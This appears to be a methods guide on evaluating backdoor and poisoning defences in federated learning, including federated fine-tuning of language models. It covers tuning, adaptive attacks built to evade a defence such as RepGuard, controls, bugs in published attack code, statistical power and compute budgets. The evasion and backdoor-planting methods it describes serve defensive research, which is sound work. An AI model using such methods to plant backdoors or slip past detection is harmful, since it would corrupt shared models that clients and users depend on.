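A method may fail on a new dataset only because nobody re-tuned it. The two main benchmarks handle tuning differently. In FLPoison, Zhang and colleagues mostly kept the original papers' settings but lowered the learning rate for some defences that converged slowly on heterogeneous data. Dao and colleagues set the server learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that has one, although they recommend 0.4 to 0.6 after finding that a higher rate makes a backdoor take hold faster and fade faster afterwards. Both approaches favour some defences over others, either because the shared setting happens to suit them or because they were tuned more carefully.

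It is fairer to give every attack and defence the same number of trial settings in each cell, say eight, and to choose among them by the same rule, using data kept out of the final test. Khan and colleagues, for example, split each client's data 10:1:1 into training, test and validation sets, and tuned on the combined validation data. The honest clients' learning rate needs a separate rule because it also affects how well backdoors work. The experimenter should choose the rate for accuracy without an attack, then keep it fixed.

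Running the original MNIST settings unchanged on the new task is also worthwhile. If a defence works on CIFAR-10 only after re-tuning, the method carries over but its published settings don't.

The experiment should also vary the strength of the attack, because a defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tested backdoors in network intrusion detection systems, using a trigger that adds a fixed amount to several features of a traffic record. With an amount of 0.5, the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time with no defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard, the paper's own defence. With an amount of 2 or more, it succeeded almost every time, with or without a defence.

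At least one attack should be designed to evade the defence being tested. RepGuard compares the internal responses of clients' models to clean data with those of a trusted model, so Tusar and Sazid built an attacker that keeps these responses close to the shared model's. It succeeded against RepGuard 39% of the time, compared with 40% for the ordinary attack. They conclude that evading RepGuard conflicts with planting the backdoor. The adapted attack did work without a defence, succeeding 79% of the time, but a better adaptation might still get past RepGuard.

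### Controls

Each defence needs four kinds of run with the same random choices: no attack and no defence, the attack alone, the defence alone, and both together.

The attack-only run shows whether there was anything to defend against. On one of Tusar and Sazid's datasets, the backdoor succeeded only 33% of the time without a defence and nearly 100% with one. They attribute the lower figure to the undefended model being a poor classifier, not to robustness.

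The defence-only run measures how much a defence itself harms the model. When Ye and colleagues ran six classical defences on WildChat clients with no attackers, between 40.0% and 46.2% of replies were safe, compared with 43.3% for the plain mean. These defences therefore had little effect on safety by themselves. Robust learning rate, by contrast, appeared to reduce performance greatly on CIFAR-10.

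Average accuracy can hide the fact that a defence shuts out unusual clients. Only 4% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed evaluate clients separately. *BackDFL* reports the lowest accuracy among honest clients as well as the average, and other experiments could easily do the same.

The experimenter should also check that the defence has no information a real server would lack. Tusar and Sazid list several such leaks in earlier work, including their own. One is scaling the features with statistics that include the test data. When they gave RepGuard the attacker's exact trigger to test clients with, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 12%.

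### Errors in published attack code

Dao and colleagues found that most of the attacks they examined add the trigger after normalising the picture, whereas a real attacker has to alter the picture before this step. Image systems usually normalise a picture by subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a standard deviation.

MNIST images are usually normalised with a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Code that writes a 1 into the normalised image creates a pixel with a brightness of 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44, a medium grey. With typical CIFAR-10 values of 0.49 and 0.25, the same code creates a light grey of 0.74. An experimenter could easily mistake the resulting difference in attack success for an effect of the dataset.

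They found other errors:

- The A3FL error mentioned earlier allowed values from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.
- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detectors, miscalculated distances in its version of DeepSight. DeepSight then missed malicious updates, which made the attack look stronger.
- Neurotoxin used the same data to train and test its backdoor, so a high score could come from memorised examples.

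The experimenter can quickly catch some of these problems by undoing the normalisation on a few triggered pictures and looking at them, and by confirming that no test example appears in the poisoned training data. Running one attack in two independent code libraries also helps, since Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their code may contain errors.

### How many methods and how many runs

A claim about ranking needs many methods. The number required for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that really exists, is roughly

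*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh *ρ*)² + 3

where *ρ* is the true correlation, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The function arctanh converts correlations to a scale on which random error has about the same size everywhere. For a correlation of 0.5, arctanh *ρ* is 0.549, so *n* is (2.80 / 0.549)² + 3, or about 29.

| True correlation | Methods needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
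| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

Rank correlations need one or two more methods. An experimenter would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 54% of the time with FLPoison's 17 defences, and about 23% of the time with its eight model-poisoning attacks. Even with 29 methods, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.73.

Noise in the scores increases the number of methods the experimenter needs to test. If a fifth of the variation in scores on each dataset is random, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.4, and the experimenter needs about 47 methods. Repeated runs reduce this noise but can't substitute for testing enough methods. Closely related methods, such as Krum and Multi-Krum, add less information than unrelated ones.

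Judging one defence requires repeated runs. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the clients the server picks. Running each seed with and without the defence gives matched pairs. In an invented example with six seeds, the defence adds 6, 9, 4, 8, 7 and 2 points of accuracy. The average gain is 6.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 8.7. With only the first three seeds, the average is 6.3, but the interval runs from 0.1 to 12.6.

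Tusar and Sazid compared the attack success rates of two defences on one dataset. With three seeds, there seemed to be a large, significant difference. With six seeds, the rates were 40.0% and 58.6%, and the difference was no longer significant. Six seeds aren't always enough either, so the experimenter should add more until the interval is narrow enough to settle the claim.

### Predict the large runs before starting them

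Writing down predictions before an experiment stops the experimenter from fitting an explanation to whatever result appears. *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI agents' judgement about research, uses a format that would work here. The agent commits to five experiments that it can't change later. It then gives the probability that a stated event will occur in each, with a reason of one or two sentences, and ranks the five by how worthwhile they are.

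A transfer test could use MNIST results to predict the probability of an event such as "trimmed mean loses fewer than five points on the BERT-sized model". The predictions can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If three events were given probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the first happened, the score would be (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.14. Predicting 0.5 every time scores 0.25. If predictions based on MNIST don't score better than predictions that ignore it, the MNIST runs added nothing.

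The simplest prediction about a ranking is that the order will stay the same. *DataDecide* (2025), which uses small language models to choose training data for larger ones, scores such predictions by decision accuracy, the share of pairs in which the option that does better in small models also does better in the large one. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate for the compute they used than ranking models of one small size. Ranking at one size can't predict a crossover, where one option overtakes another as models grow, but *DataDecide* infers that crossovers were fairly rare.

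*Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests judging small runs before starting large ones by dividing the spread between models' scores by the noise in each model's scores late in training. Across a set of language benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the spread nor the noise was useful alone. Neither paper involves attackers, and attacks may well produce more crossovers. Still, a low ratio on MNIST would reveal the ceiling problem before the large runs begin.

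### Which tools to use

Four open-source tools cover parts of the sequence:

| Tool | Supports | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| FLPoison | 15 attacks and 17 defences on images, both untargeted poisoning and backdoors, three training algorithms | text |
| BackFed | 14 backdoor attacks and 17 defences, images and text, random selection of clients | untargeted poisoning, and published tests on models above 20 million parameters |
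| OpenFedLLM | fine-tuning large language models across clients | a ready-made set of poisoning attacks and defences |
| FedLLM-Bench | language data divided among real users | a ready-made set of poisoning attacks and defences |

FLPoison suits the two-by-two design, and BackFed suits the smaller text models. Ye and colleagues built their experiments on OpenFedLLM. FedLLM-Bench would be useful for a follow-up with realistic clients, but its user groups would break the fixed data split. FLPoison and BackFed together have at most 25 different defences, because at least nine appear in both, so a ranking study with 29 would need at least four more.

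Changing tools also changes the code, and differences caused by the code could be mistaken for an effect of the model. To guard against this, one can run the same cell in both tools and check that the results agree, or use one library for the aggregation rules throughout. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides rules and attacks that work on ordinary PyTorch tensors and NumPy arrays, so the same code could process updates from ResNet-18 and from LoRA.

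### What it costs and what to drop first

Suppose the experimenter tests two attacks and two defences, and adapts one further attack to each defence. Pairing each ordinary attack, or no attack, with each defence, or no defence, gives nine conditions. Running each adapted attack with and without its defence adds four. Repeating these 13 conditions with six seeds takes 78 runs. Trying eight settings for each of the four attacks and two defences adds 48, for a total of 126 runs per cell.

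These are rough estimates for one modern GPU:

| Cells | Hours per run | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network: MNIST, CIFAR-10, word counts | 0.1 | 378 | 38 |
| ResNet-18: MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 252 | 126 |
| LSTM | 0.1 | 126 | 13 |
| BERT-sized transformer, three versions | 0.5 | 378 | 189 |
| Seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA, one base model | 17 | 126 | 2,142 |

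The last row is extrapolated from a run by Tao and colleagues that took two hours and 35 minutes with three clients per round. Such a run needn't require expensive hardware, since Ye and colleagues used a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and stored the base model in 8-bit numbers.

Some attacks and defences add a lot of running time. On a small MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found that DnC took 735 times as long as the plain mean and DeepSight 1.7 million times as long, while the Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training. The defence ratios exaggerate the added time because averaging such small updates takes almost no time. In BackFed, eight aggregation rules took between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds per round, and the plain mean took 0.35.

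The largest model accounts for about 85% of the total, so reducing its share would save the most. Using a model with three billion parameters would cut that share to roughly 900 hours, and Zhao and colleagues found that attack success without a defence hardly changed between three and 70 billion parameters in the Llama family. Testing only one attack, one defence and the adapted attack on this model would reduce its share further, to about 440 hours. If that is still too much, the experimenter can stop at the BERT-sized models and limit the claim to them. The two-by-two design alone takes about 150 hours.

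The controls and repeated seeds should be the last to go, because the other runs are hard to interpret without them.

A ranking study needs much more compute. Testing 29 defences against one attack, with the same seeds and tuning, takes 600 runs per cell. Those runs take about 300 GPU-hours with ResNet-18 and 10,200 with the seven-billion-parameter model.

### Judging a paper that has only MNIST results

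Most readers will have to judge someone else's small experiment rather than run their own. *TinyGuard* justifies using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by arguing that established benchmarks isolate the attack's effect from the complications of large datasets. That is a good reason to start with them, but a claim that results transfer has to hold when those complications are present. The paper's 50 clients have heterogeneous data, which counts in its favour, but attacks such as sign flipping and enlarged gradients are a weak test.

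These questions, several of which draw on the pitfalls that Khan and colleagues describe, help to decide how far to trust such a paper:

1. **Did the attack do clear damage with no defence?** If not, the defence's score is uninformative.
2. **How accurate is the defended model when nobody attacks?** A low attack success rate may come from a broken model.
3. **How much do the clients' data differ?** Results on identically distributed data often get worse on a harsher split of the same digits.
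4. **Did the researchers adapt an attack to the defence and vary its strength?** If they used only random noise or sign flipping, assume that a serious attacker would do better.
5. **Does the defence need something the target system lacks?** Examples are clean data on the server, a history for each client, or the exact number of attackers.
6. **How many malicious updates did the server receive?** The percentage of malicious clients is hard to interpret without the number of rounds and the way the server picks clients.
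7. **Are there several seeds, with intervals?** A gap of a few points from a single run may be chance.
8. **Would the explanation for the result still hold in the larger model?** A defence that relies on honest updates being close together needs a new test wherever they may spread out.
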